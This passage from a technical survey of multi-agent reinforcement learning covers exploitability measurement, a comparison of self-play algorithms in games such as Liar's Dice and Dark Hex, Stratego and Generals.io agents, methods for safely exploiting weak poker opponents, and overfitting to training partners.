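Constant bluffing gets the best average because no opponent in the pool calls often enough to punish it. But its worst case is the same as never bluffing's, and both are 0.25 below what the equilibrium policy guarantees. Adding three opponents who call every bet reverses the ranking. Constant bluffing then averages 0.70, the equilibrium policy 0.75 and never bluffing 0.80. The worst-case values don't change, because they depend only on the policy and the rules.

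In experiments, too, lower exploitability hasn't always meant better head-to-head results. Johanson and colleagues found that poker strategies with better worst-case results didn't always do better in tournaments. Act1 was the least exploitable competition bot in Lisý and Bowling's tests, but it lost to Slumbot in direct play. In 13-card Goofspiel, *NashDreamer* reports no difference in head-to-head win rates between its agents and the ordinary ones, even though its R-NaD version had less than half the approximate NashConv of plain R-NaD. Solly won an average of 0.17 units per round (standard error 0.15) over 100 hands against pairs of elite human players, but trained attackers took 0.25 from it in the same game.

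Playing an agent against a near-equilibrium opponent is not enough to measure how exploitable the agent is, because such an opponent does little to exploit its mistakes. In *Approximate exploitability*, a near-equilibrium player took only 30% of the available winnings from a weak agent in Leduc poker.

More sophisticated rating methods help with cycles inside the pool. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses two such methods to compare search programs, but neither can account for an opponent that isn't in the pool. Li and colleagues also warn that programs developed against fixed opponents may overfit to those opponents' flaws, so they replace the opponent with the current champion as development proceeds. Pool results still help predict performance against similar opponents, but they don't measure the worst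 case.

### What to report

An exploitability estimate is hard to interpret without a description of the attack. A credible report should cover at least the following:

- **Attacker budget.** This includes the algorithm, the number of training steps and games, and the attacker's winnings over the course of training. If they were still rising at the end, a longer attack would probably have won more. Results from different budgets aren't comparable.
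- **Seeds.** The report should give the number of attackers per seat separately from the number of independently trained policies, and both the best and the mean attacker result. Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates it slightly, so the winning attacker should play a fresh set of games for the final figure.
- **Access to the victim.** Solly's attackers only played games against it, while LBR and ABR also used the victim's action probabilities. A failed attack with less access is weaker evidence that the policy is sound.
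- **Search settings on both sides.** LBR's results changed several-fold with its bet sizes and the round in which it started betting. If the victim searches during play, its search budget matters too: in Go, ABR took much longer to find an exploit when the victim ran more simulations per move.

Researchers should also state whether the figure is NashConv or half of it, and what the payoffs are. Running the same attacker on a smaller game where exploitability is known shows how much exploitability the attacker tends to miss, though it may miss more in the large game.

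## How self-play methods compare in large hidden-information games

There are proofs that fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimization converge, and that plain gradient self-play cycles. These proofs don't cover neural networks given a limited amount of training, so the methods have to be compared by experiment. In the largest comparison so far, Rudolph and colleagues did 7,000 training runs with seven algorithms and calculated exact exploitability throughout. The methods built on the classical algorithms did no better than ordinary policy-gradient learning with a strong entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping some randomness.

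### Five games with exact exploitability

Most earlier papers on these methods calculated exact exploitability only in tiny games, usually Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test the wrong skill. A network playing Leduc meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to get its probabilities exactly right, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

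The comparison uses five larger games. One is a version of Liar's Dice in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a bid on how many of the four dice show a given face until one of them challenges. The other four are ordinary and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on a 3 × 3 board with each player's moves hidden from the other. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another in the ordinary version but loses the turn in the abrupt version. A win scores 1 and a loss −1.

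| Game | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

Dark Hex is unusual because the first player has a deterministic policy that always wins. The first player therefore never needs to randomise, and the second player always loses against perfect play.

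The four board games have between 19 and 29 billion positions each, too many to walk through after every training run. The program represents the two players' policies as lists x and y, each containing the probabilities of that player's own sequences of actions. The expected payoff is xᵀAy, where A is a table of payoffs for pairs of sequences. Multiplying A by y gives the payoff of every sequence player 1 could follow against y, and one backward pass through player 1's information states finds the best response. This representation is about a thousand times more compact than the game tree. The table is still too big to store, so the program regenerates its entries as needed and splits the work by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. On a 24-core server, finding best responses took 11 seconds in Liar's Dice and 27 to 47 seconds in the board games. OpenSpiel, the standard software library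 for this research, ran out of memory on all five games.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 runs

| Algorithm | Basis |
|---|---|
| NFSP (neural fictitious self-play) | Fictitious play |
| PSRO | Double oracle |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimization, with networks that estimate regret |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a magnet that moves in stages |
| PPO | Policy gradient with an entropy bonus |
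| PPG (phasic policy gradient) | PPO with separate phases for training the value estimate |
| MMD (magnetic mirror descent) | PPO with an extra penalty for distance from the current policy |

Rudolph and colleagues call PPO, PPG and MMD generic policy-gradient methods. For each algorithm in each game, they drew 50 random combinations of settings, mostly by multiplying the default values by powers of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained each combination for 10 million steps with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then took the five combinations with the lowest average exploitability and trained each with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the first round would not skew the results. This added 1,750 runs. All the runs together took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

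The three generic methods reached the lowest exploitability and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO did badly in most, although in Dark Hex several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. PSRO's best responses in this study come from Q-learning and are nearly deterministic, which suits a game where a single deterministic policy is enough for an equilibrium.

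In a check on their implementation, Rudolph and colleagues report that MMD's exploitability is approximately 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. An opponent who wins 57% of games and loses 43%, for example, earns an average of 0.14 per game. PSRO's exploitability is far higher, and the maximum is 1.

| Game | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting | Best tenth, with longer best-response training |
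|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 or less | 0.99 | 0.88 or less |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 or less | 0.99 | 0.93 or less |
| Dark Hex | 0.72 or less | 1.00 | 0.97 or less |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 or less | 1.00 | 0.93 or less |

The last column comes from a follow-up that used 20 times as many games to train each best response. The longer training for each response made PSRO worse, probably because the total number of steps stayed the same, so PSRO ran fewer iterations.

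Head-to-head games gave a similar ranking. The table shows MMD's average score against the other algorithms, with each side moving first in half the games. The published tables don't include R-NaD.

| Game | PPO | PPG | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
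| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Even the best networks were far from equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues also solved the board games with classical methods, which store a separate entry for every information state instead of using a network. After 512 iterations, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization had an exploitability of 0.0004 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.0010 in Abrupt Dark Hex, hundreds of times lower than MMD's. When such a method fits in memory, it is still the better way to find an equilibrium.

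These solutions also help explain the ranking. Fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 after 512 iterations in three of the four board games. A neural version can compute far fewer accurate best responses, so slow convergence would limit its performance even if its networks learned perfectly. Classical counterfactual regret minimization does not have this problem, so ESCHER's poor results probably come from the adaptation to neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues point out that ESCHER must collect its training games with a uniformly random policy, which makes it hard to cover the situations that matter.

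### Limits of the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established that generic policy-gradient methods are generally as good as or better than the alternatives. Four of the five games they tested closely resemble each other, and the ranking of methods still varied somewhat across the five. The study tested one algorithm from each classical family: the original NFSP from 2016, the original PSRO from 2017 and a recent form of neural regret minimization. Researchers have since published dozens of variants, especially of PSRO, and any of them might do better.

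Training was also limited to 10 million steps. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after that, so a slow starter might catch up. Good settings could differ from the defaults by more than a factor of eight, or depend on choices the study didn't vary, such as the type of optimizer.

The defaults may have favoured the generic methods. Their default entropy bonus came from the earlier MMD paper, which used Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex as test games, while most of NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker. But ESCHER's defaults came mainly from Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger form of Dark Hex, so unsuitable defaults are a poor explanation for its results. Rudolph and colleagues had also predicted the outcome, and one of them led the development of MMD. They acknowledge that readers should scrutinise how they tuned the rival methods, and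 they published the code, settings and results of every run.

### Strong regularization in the winning methods

All three winning methods add an entropy bonus and limit the size of each update, so the result doesn't show that plain self-play works. Up to a constant, an entropy bonus with coefficient α is the same as a penalty of α KL(π, uniform), so it acts as a magnet at the uniform policy. PPO limits updates by clipping, which at the default setting removes any gain from changing a sampled action's probability by more than about 10%. With the entropy bonus and clipping, PPO does roughly what MMD does.

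The strength of the entropy bonus greatly affected the results. On average, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest exploitability, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. When Rudolph and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict exploitability from the settings, the entropy coefficient was the most influential setting in 13 of the 15 combinations of generic method and game. Both exceptions were in Dark Hex, where the first player does not need to randomise.

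The small default entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning libraries come mostly from single-agent problems, where randomness helps exploration at first but later hurts performance. In a hidden-information game, a bonus that small may be too weak to stop strategies from cycling. This could be why PPO is so often a weak baseline in earlier papers.

The study never tried self-play without a bonus for randomness. The lowest coefficient in its range was 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Its results are therefore compatible with the theory of cycling. They suggest that a simple learner with a strong bonus for randomness can achieve what fictitious play and double oracle achieve with a growing collection of past opponents.

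### Noise from equilibrium play

PPO has another weakness in these games. To decide whether an action was good, it needs the action's advantage, which is the expected payoff after the action minus the expected payoff in that state, V(s). The usual method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), follows the game as it was actually played and adds up the surprises along the way:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), advantage estimate = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

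Here r_t is the reward at step t, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later surprises count.

Fan and Farina (2026) observe in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that later temporal-difference errors include noise from the actions players randomly draw from their mixed policies. In a single-agent problem, this noise mostly fades as the policy becomes deterministic. An equilibrium policy often has to keep mixing, so the noise remains even if the estimate of the value function V is perfect.

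They illustrate this with matching pennies. Suppose the matching player shows heads and the other player, who can't see the coin, shows heads or tails with equal probability. The true advantage of heads is 0. With λ = 1, GAE estimates it as +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, so the average over 100 games still has a standard error of 0.1.

The remedy, which Fan and Farina call Q-boosting, trains a network to estimate the value Q(s, a) of every action in a state. During training, this network can see both players' hidden information, while the policy still sees only its own. V(s) is then the average of these values, weighted by the current policy, and each surprise becomes

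δ⁺_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t).

The advantage estimate is Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) plus the discounted sum of these new surprises. If Q is exact, the surprises are all zero, and the estimate in matching pennies is 0 in every game. If Q is inaccurate, the method replaces the noise with the network's errors. Fan and Farina prove that this estimate has a smaller average squared error than GAE with a perfect V if Q is close enough to the truth and the values of later actions differ.

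In mid-sized games where exploitability could be calculated exactly, the improved algorithm produced policies that were more than 15% less exploitable than those from tuned versions of MMD, PPG and two forms of PPO. A 15% reduction would lower a policy's exploitability from 0.14 to about 0.12, which is useful but leaves most of the gap to equilibrium.

The same algorithm also did well in larger games. It beat PerfectDou, the previous best agent for the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, with a matched training budget. In no-limit hold'em, it beat the poker program Slumbot without searching during play or limiting itself to a fixed list of raises. These are head-to-head results, and the 2016 version of Slumbot was itself highly exploitable, so a win against Slumbot is weak evidence of how exploitable the winner is.

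### DeepNash and Ataraxos in Stratego

Stratego is far too large for an exact exploitability calculation. DeepNash, DeepMind's R-NaD agent, won 42 of its 50 ranked games against human players on the Gravon website in 2022, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. It also won at least 97% of its games against each existing Stratego program it faced.

Those results show expert play, but the agent played only a few games against each of many opponents, so none had much chance to study it. Perolat and colleagues did not estimate how much an opponent trained to beat the agent would win.

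A later agent, Ataraxos, uses a simpler learning method, described in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint November 2025). *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that Ataraxos reached superhuman play with a single regularized policy-gradient learner based on MMD. Ataraxos also deploys an average of the network's weights from different points in training and searches for better moves during play. The preprint puts the cost at a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier efforts.

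Ataraxos is the strongest evidence that the ranking from the 3 × 3 boards carries over to a much larger game. It is weaker evidence about equilibrium, because its superhuman results came against people and don't show how much an opponent trained to beat it would win.

### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players move armies around a grid, see only the area near their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's base. Both players move at the same time, every half second. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for it with PPO. The agent played only against its current self, not a league of past versions. It had no human games to imitate, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

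This is still regularized self-play. The method used PPO's usual clipping and an entropy bonus whose coefficient fell from 0.05 to about 0.006 over training. Straka and colleagues note that adding a penalty for distance from the previous policy would turn the method into MMD, but they left it out to save computation.

An untrained program moving at random almost never finds the opponent's base on a full-sized map, so early training placed the two bases a few steps apart and gradually increased the distance. The program also trained on only the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. This method, taken from Ataraxos, more than halved the time per iteration by skipping positions where the outcome was already clear.

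Training took seven days on four H200 GPUs, a small fraction of the compute the AlphaStar league used, though StarCraft II is a more complicated game.

Straka and colleagues then froze the agent and entered it in the game's public rankings for two months.

| Opponents | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa, whom players regard as the best ever | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu, the other top-rated human | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |
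| All humans rated 100 or above | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| All humans | 877 | 192 | 82.0% |

The first two rows include 15 games played after the two months ended. The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings. The result against shimatetsu is the least certain, since a player as strong as shimatetsu would do at least that well in about 3% of 50-game series.

Mithraaaa played the same frozen agent 256 times, far more than any human played DeepNash. A weakness that an expert could easily find and repeat would probably have shown up. However, a trained attacker can play millions of games, and Straka and colleagues report win rates and ratings but no exploitability estimate. The agent's 67 losses to Mithraaaa don't measure exploitability either, because even an equilibrium player would lose some games with this much hidden information.

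The version that played online was a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations. To test whether averaging helped, Straka and colleagues saved both the average and the latest network from three large training runs. Every 1,000 iterations, the two played 500 games against each other. At first the average lost, because the untrained starting weights still made up much of it (more than a third after 1,000 iterations). From iteration 4,000 on, it was ahead at every check in all three runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points (a score of about 59%). By iteration 39,000, the lead had shrunk to 32 points (about 55%).

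Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes between updates and preserves replies to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Both effects should make the agent harder to exploit, but games between an average and its latest network can't confirm that. Maidment and colleagues' exact measurements in small games are better evidence.

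## Exploiting weak opponents and what it risks

Most opponents are weaker than the worst case that an equilibrium policy guards against. Researchers, working mostly on poker, have developed several compromises between exploiting such opponents and playing safely.

### What equilibrium play earns from mistakes

Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium policy in poker wins against weak players, but it profits from only some of their mistakes. An action lowers the opponent's expected winnings only if another action would earn more against the equilibrium policy. Where equilibrium play mixes two actions, both earn the same, so choosing one of them too often doesn't reduce the opponent's expected winnings.

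*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives exact figures for Kuhn poker. In this game, each player antes one chip, receives a jack, queen or king, and can bet one more chip. The table shows average winnings in chips per hand.

| Opponent | Equilibrium policy wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets and folds to every bet | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calls nearly every bet | 0.096 | 0.375 |
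| Never bluffs, and calls only with a king | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Always bluffs with a jack and always calls with a queen | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The first opponent folds even with a king, so it loses chips to any player who bets. The last two err only in how often they choose between actions that earn the same at equilibrium, so the equilibrium policy wins nothing from them.

The gap between what equilibrium play wins and what a best response would win can be much larger. *StratFormer* uses test opponents for Leduc poker that differ from equilibrium only in situations where equilibrium play already randomizes between actions. The most aggressive of them would lose 1.26 big blinds per hand to a best response, but the equilibrium policy won only 0.02 per hand from it over 9,000 hands.

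### Restricted Nash responses

One compromise is to limit how much a policy can lose. McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004) proposed ε-safe strategies, which in the worst case earn at most ε less than the value of the game. A player with a model of the opponent would pick the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against that model. Finding that strategy directly took too much computation in all but tiny games.

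Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a practical way to compute such policies by changing the game. Before each hand, a hidden coin flip forces the opponent to follow the model m with probability p, and otherwise leaves it free to play anything. The player then solves

max_π [p · J(π, m) + (1 − p) · min_σ J(π, σ)].

The solution is a restricted Nash response, which is an equilibrium policy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. Ordinary equilibrium solvers can handle the modified game because it is still zero-sum.

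Suppose the model is the rock-heavy opponent from earlier, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The solution has three stages:

| Probability p | Restricted Nash response | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | One third rock, two thirds paper | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

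Below 2/3, the free opponent can cancel the model's bias by playing less rock, so their combined play is still uniform. Above 2/3, the model alone makes rock more than a third of the combined play, so the free opponent can't cancel the bias. The player then stops playing scissors, which does worst against the model, but still plays some rock to protect against an opponent who plays scissors.

Always playing paper becomes better when p/4 − (1 − p) exceeds p/6 − (1 − p)/3, which happens when p is above 8/9. This last step adds 1/12 to the gain but 2/3 to the worst-case loss.

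A simpler compromise is to choose at random, each round, between the best response and the equilibrium policy. Playing paper in a third of the rounds and the uniform mixture in the rest also risks 1/3, but gains only 1/12, half as much as the restricted response.

No policy with the same worst-case loss earns more against the model than the restricted response does. Such a policy would earn more when the coin forces the opponent to follow the model and no less when the opponent is free, so it would have been a better solution to the modified game. This guarantee depends on the model being correct.

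Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They watched seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands each, and modeled each one in a simplified version of the game. They then computed a best response and a restricted response to each model, choosing p to keep the restricted response's exploitability near 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows the results for A60, a very weak program, in the same unit. The other seven opponents include the near-equilibrium policy.

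| Policy | Winnings from A60 | Average against seven other opponents | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 7 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | 93 | 51 | 0 |

The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium policy did, and avoided the heavy losses that the best response suffered. But it earned less than the near-equilibrium policy against the other programs, so it is the better choice only if the opponent is likely to resemble A60.

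A player can also prepare several responses and choose among them during a match. Johanson and colleagues gave a selection algorithm four restricted responses, each built against a different program, and had it favour those that were winning. In 1,000-hand matches against two unrelated competition programs, this combination won more than the near-equilibrium policy. The same algorithm did poorly when it was given four best responses instead.

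### Adjusting trust to the amount of data

A single value of p applies the same trust to the whole model, even though a player usually has far more data about an opponent's first decisions than about rare later ones. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this causes three problems for restricted Nash responses:

- As p rises, the response keeps improving against the model but eventually gets worse against the real opponent, because it exploits errors in the model.
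- With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable.
- Hands in which the opponent played against itself were no use as data. The model had to guess what the opponent would do in situations that its own play never reached. Useful data came from games against a player who never folded and called or raised at random.

Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets a separate probability for each information state. In state s, the restricted opponent plays

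c(s) · m(a | s) + (1 − c(s)) · σ′(a | s),

where σ′ is its free choice and c(s) is the trust in the model at that point. Trust depends on n(s), the number of times the player has seen the opponent act in that state. One rule raises c(s) in a straight line from zero at no observations to a chosen maximum at ten. Another sets it to the maximum times n(s)/(1 + n(s)), which gives half the maximum after one observation and nine tenths after nine. Where there are no observations, the player assumes a worst-case opponent instead of guessing.

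Johanson and Bowling tested this against an overly aggressive hold'em program. With the straight-line rule, the responses did not overfit and remained useful when the data came from self-play. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the responses gained very little but were only slightly more exploitable than equilibrium play. A rule that gave the data full weight after a single observation still overfitted, so filling in missing data with a worst-case opponent does not prevent overfitting by itself.

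### Safe exploitation

Data-biased responses still lose if the opponent changes. Safe exploitation is stricter, requiring that over the whole match the player earn at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a player can meet this condition by risking only what they have already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

The player keeps an allowance k, which starts at zero. In each round, it chooses the policy π_t that earns the most against its model, from among those that guarantee at least v − k. Afterwards it updates the allowance to

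k + J(π_t, b_t) − v,

where b_t is what the opponent did. The new allowance can't be negative, because π_t guaranteed at least v − k. After T rounds, the player's expected payoffs add up to Tv plus the remaining allowance, so they can never total less than Tv.

The update uses the average payoff of π_t against the opponent's play, not the actual result of the round. Otherwise a player could win a few hands by luck, treat the winnings as a gift, and then lose them by taking real risks.

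Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors forfeits a round, which gives the player 1 point. The allowance rises to 1, so the player can try paper in the next round. If the opponent plays scissors, the allowance falls to zero and the player returns to the uniform mixture, having lost nothing overall. If the opponent plays rock, the allowance grows to 2.

Without forfeits, the allowance stays at zero, because every move earns 0 against the uniform mixture. Safe exploitation therefore works only if the opponent makes mistakes that lower its payoff against equilibrium play. The last two Kuhn players in the table never make such mistakes, so a safe exploiter can't profit from them, although a best response would win a quarter of a chip per hand.

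The method also needs enough information to estimate how much the opponent's mistakes give away. If the opponent folds without showing its cards, the player must assume it held the hand with which its play gave away the least, or lose the guarantee.

Computation is another limit. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, note that these algorithms have worked in small games, where players typically know an equilibrium in advance, but that current methods for finding one don't scale to games like no-limit hold'em. They extend safe exploitation to approximate equilibria. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* instead adjusts the policy by search during play. Its method moves smoothly between equilibrium and exploitation and limits how exploitable the resulting policy can become.

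### Opponent-exploiting agents from 2026

In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) judged that opponent modelling had so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. Three methods from 2026 have made measurable gains, but only in small games.

AlphaExploitem uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to read the earlier hands of a session. Murgoci and colleagues trained it with PPO against its own past versions and a set of hand-written weak players, and tested it against those players and new ones. The table gives average winnings per hand. The best-response column is an average of their figures for individual opponents.

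| Opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem | AlphaExploitem without past hands | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Hiding the earlier hands from AlphaExploitem roughly halved its winnings in Leduc, so much of the gain came from adapting to the opponent during the session. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. Its raw winnings in Leduc support this, but the new opponents were also weaker. It captured about 62% of the possible gain over equilibrium play against familiar opponents and 45% against new ones. In Kuhn poker the share fell from about 90% to about 40%.

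Murgoci and colleagues did not measure how exploitable AlphaExploitem is. In Leduc poker, it nearly broke even against an equilibrium policy, but such a policy does little to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

*StratFormer* also uses a transformer, along with running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises. It first learns to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium policy, then shifts towards best responses. The weaker the training opponent, the less it is rewarded for imitating equilibrium play.

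Against twelve new Leduc opponents, StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play. A best response would have gained about 0.46, so StratFormer achieved roughly 23% of the possible gain. Most of the average came from one very aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Its mean gain against the other eleven was only 0.041. The same generator produced the test opponents and the 50 training opponents, so the test included no new kinds of player.

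StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play against an opponent who called slightly too often, probably because it bluffed someone who rarely folded. It also did 0.050 worse against an equilibrium policy. The paper calls this near-equilibrium safety but doesn't report how much a best response would win against StratFormer.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measure that risk before every change of policy. Their method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, starts from equilibrium play and repeats four steps at set points in a match:

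1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in broad groups of situations, and compute confidence intervals that stay valid however often the agent checks them.
2. Where an interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium frequency, add the smallest deviation consistent with the data to the model.
3. Compute restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
4. Calculate exactly how exploitable each candidate is, and use it only if the figure is within a fixed budget.

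The last step doesn't depend on the model, so a bad model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its exploitability above the budget. Li and Huang set the budget at 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc poker and played 800-hand matches against 24 opponents. The gains below compare the agent's winnings with those of equilibrium play in the final fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
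|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between best response to the model and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Confidence-scheduled restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The scheduled method captured 18% of the possible gain. It earned almost as much as the coin flip and was less than a tenth as exploitable. Most of that advantage comes from the restricted response, since a fixed p of 0.5 did nearly as well. However, the exact check provides a guarantee that a fixed p lacks. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 gained more but reached an exploitability of 0.248.

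The method needs no training opponents, so every opponent is new to it. Its main weakness is that it is slow to confirm an opponent's errors. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires on the order of 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations for most groups of situations. Among twelve opponents with small errors spread across many decisions, the agent began exploiting one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

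The agent can also miss large errors if they occur in rare situations. In a bigger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.30 chips per hand, but the agent won nothing extra from any of them in 800 hands. The exact check also requires a full best-response calculation, so the method only works in games small enough to allow one.

### Opponents who feign weakness

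*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, a 2024 paper, treats safety against deceptive opponents and robustness to errors in the opponent model as separate requirements. More data reduces ordinary modelling errors, but it can make deception more effective, because the longer an agent observes a feigned weakness, the more confident it becomes that the weakness is real.

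Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then switches to only scissors after 100 rounds. An agent that always plays paper gains 25 points on average before the switch and loses them all in the next 25 rounds. The restricted response, which plays rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, gains about 17 points and takes 50 rounds to lose them. Both agents need to notice the switch, but the second has twice as long before its gains are gone.

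If the agent plays the uniform mixture while it gathers evidence, the opponent can even feign weakness without losing anything until the agent starts to exploit it. Safe exploitation prevents this deception, because the allowance doesn't grow when the opponent's play loses nothing.

Li and Huang tested a similar trick in Leduc. Their opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response against the agent. With the budget, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match. An agent with the same detector but no budget could play a full best response to its model of the opponent, and it lost 1.25 chips per hand.

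The other two agents have had no comparable test. *StratFormer* leaves opponents who change strategy to future work. The agent's running counts start from the first hand, so after 300 hands of feigned weakness and 100 of the new strategy, three quarters of the data would still come from the old one. One of AlphaExploitem's Kuhn opponents does alternate between styles, but it switches every 50 hands regardless of what the agent does.

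Li and Huang's budget limits the expected loss in each hand, but not over the whole match. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand would permit an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, although their test opponents took far less. Ganzfried and Sandholm's allowance would permit no expected loss relative to the value of the game, but it would stop the agent from exploiting opponents whose errors lose them nothing against equilibrium play.

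## Overfitting to training partners

Agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits. Each learns something close to a best response to its partner, which can be a poor response to anyone else. In games that require coordination, such agents can do well together but badly with equally capable partners from another training run.

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Every agent could see the landmarks and the other agents, but the agents developed favourite landmarks instead of watching where the others went. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes.

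Matiisen and colleagues tested how well the agents could adapt by putting each one with two scripted agents that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The table shows how often the group covered all three landmarks.

| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

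The three trained agents together succeeded in 48% of episodes. With scripted partners, Agent 3 succeeded more often than that when its favourite landmark was free, but almost always failed when it was taken. Randomly reordering the agents at the start of each training episode largely fixed the problem, because no agent could rely on a particular partner's habits. Training with several versions of each partner did not fix it.

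### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general test for this problem, called joint policy correlation:

1. Train several pairs of agents in the same way, changing only the random seed.
2. Let the first player from each pair play with the second player from every pair, and record the two players' total reward.
3. Average the results of the original pairs to get D, and those of the swapped pairs to get O.
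4. Compute the proportional loss, (D − O) / D.

They applied it to a game of laser tag on a grid, in which each player sees only the area around it. A player who hits the other twice with a light beam earns a point and sends the target to a new starting position. The target loses no points, so the game isn't zero-sum. On one small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so swapping partners reduced the agents' reward by 34.2%, although every pair had trained in the same way.

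Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents with the parallel version of PSRO, in which each policy learns against a mixture of others.

| Map | Training | Original pairs (D) | Swapped pairs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | One partner | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Small 2 | Population | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Small 3 | One partner | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Small 3 | Population | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
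| Small 4 | One partner | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Small 4 | Population | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |

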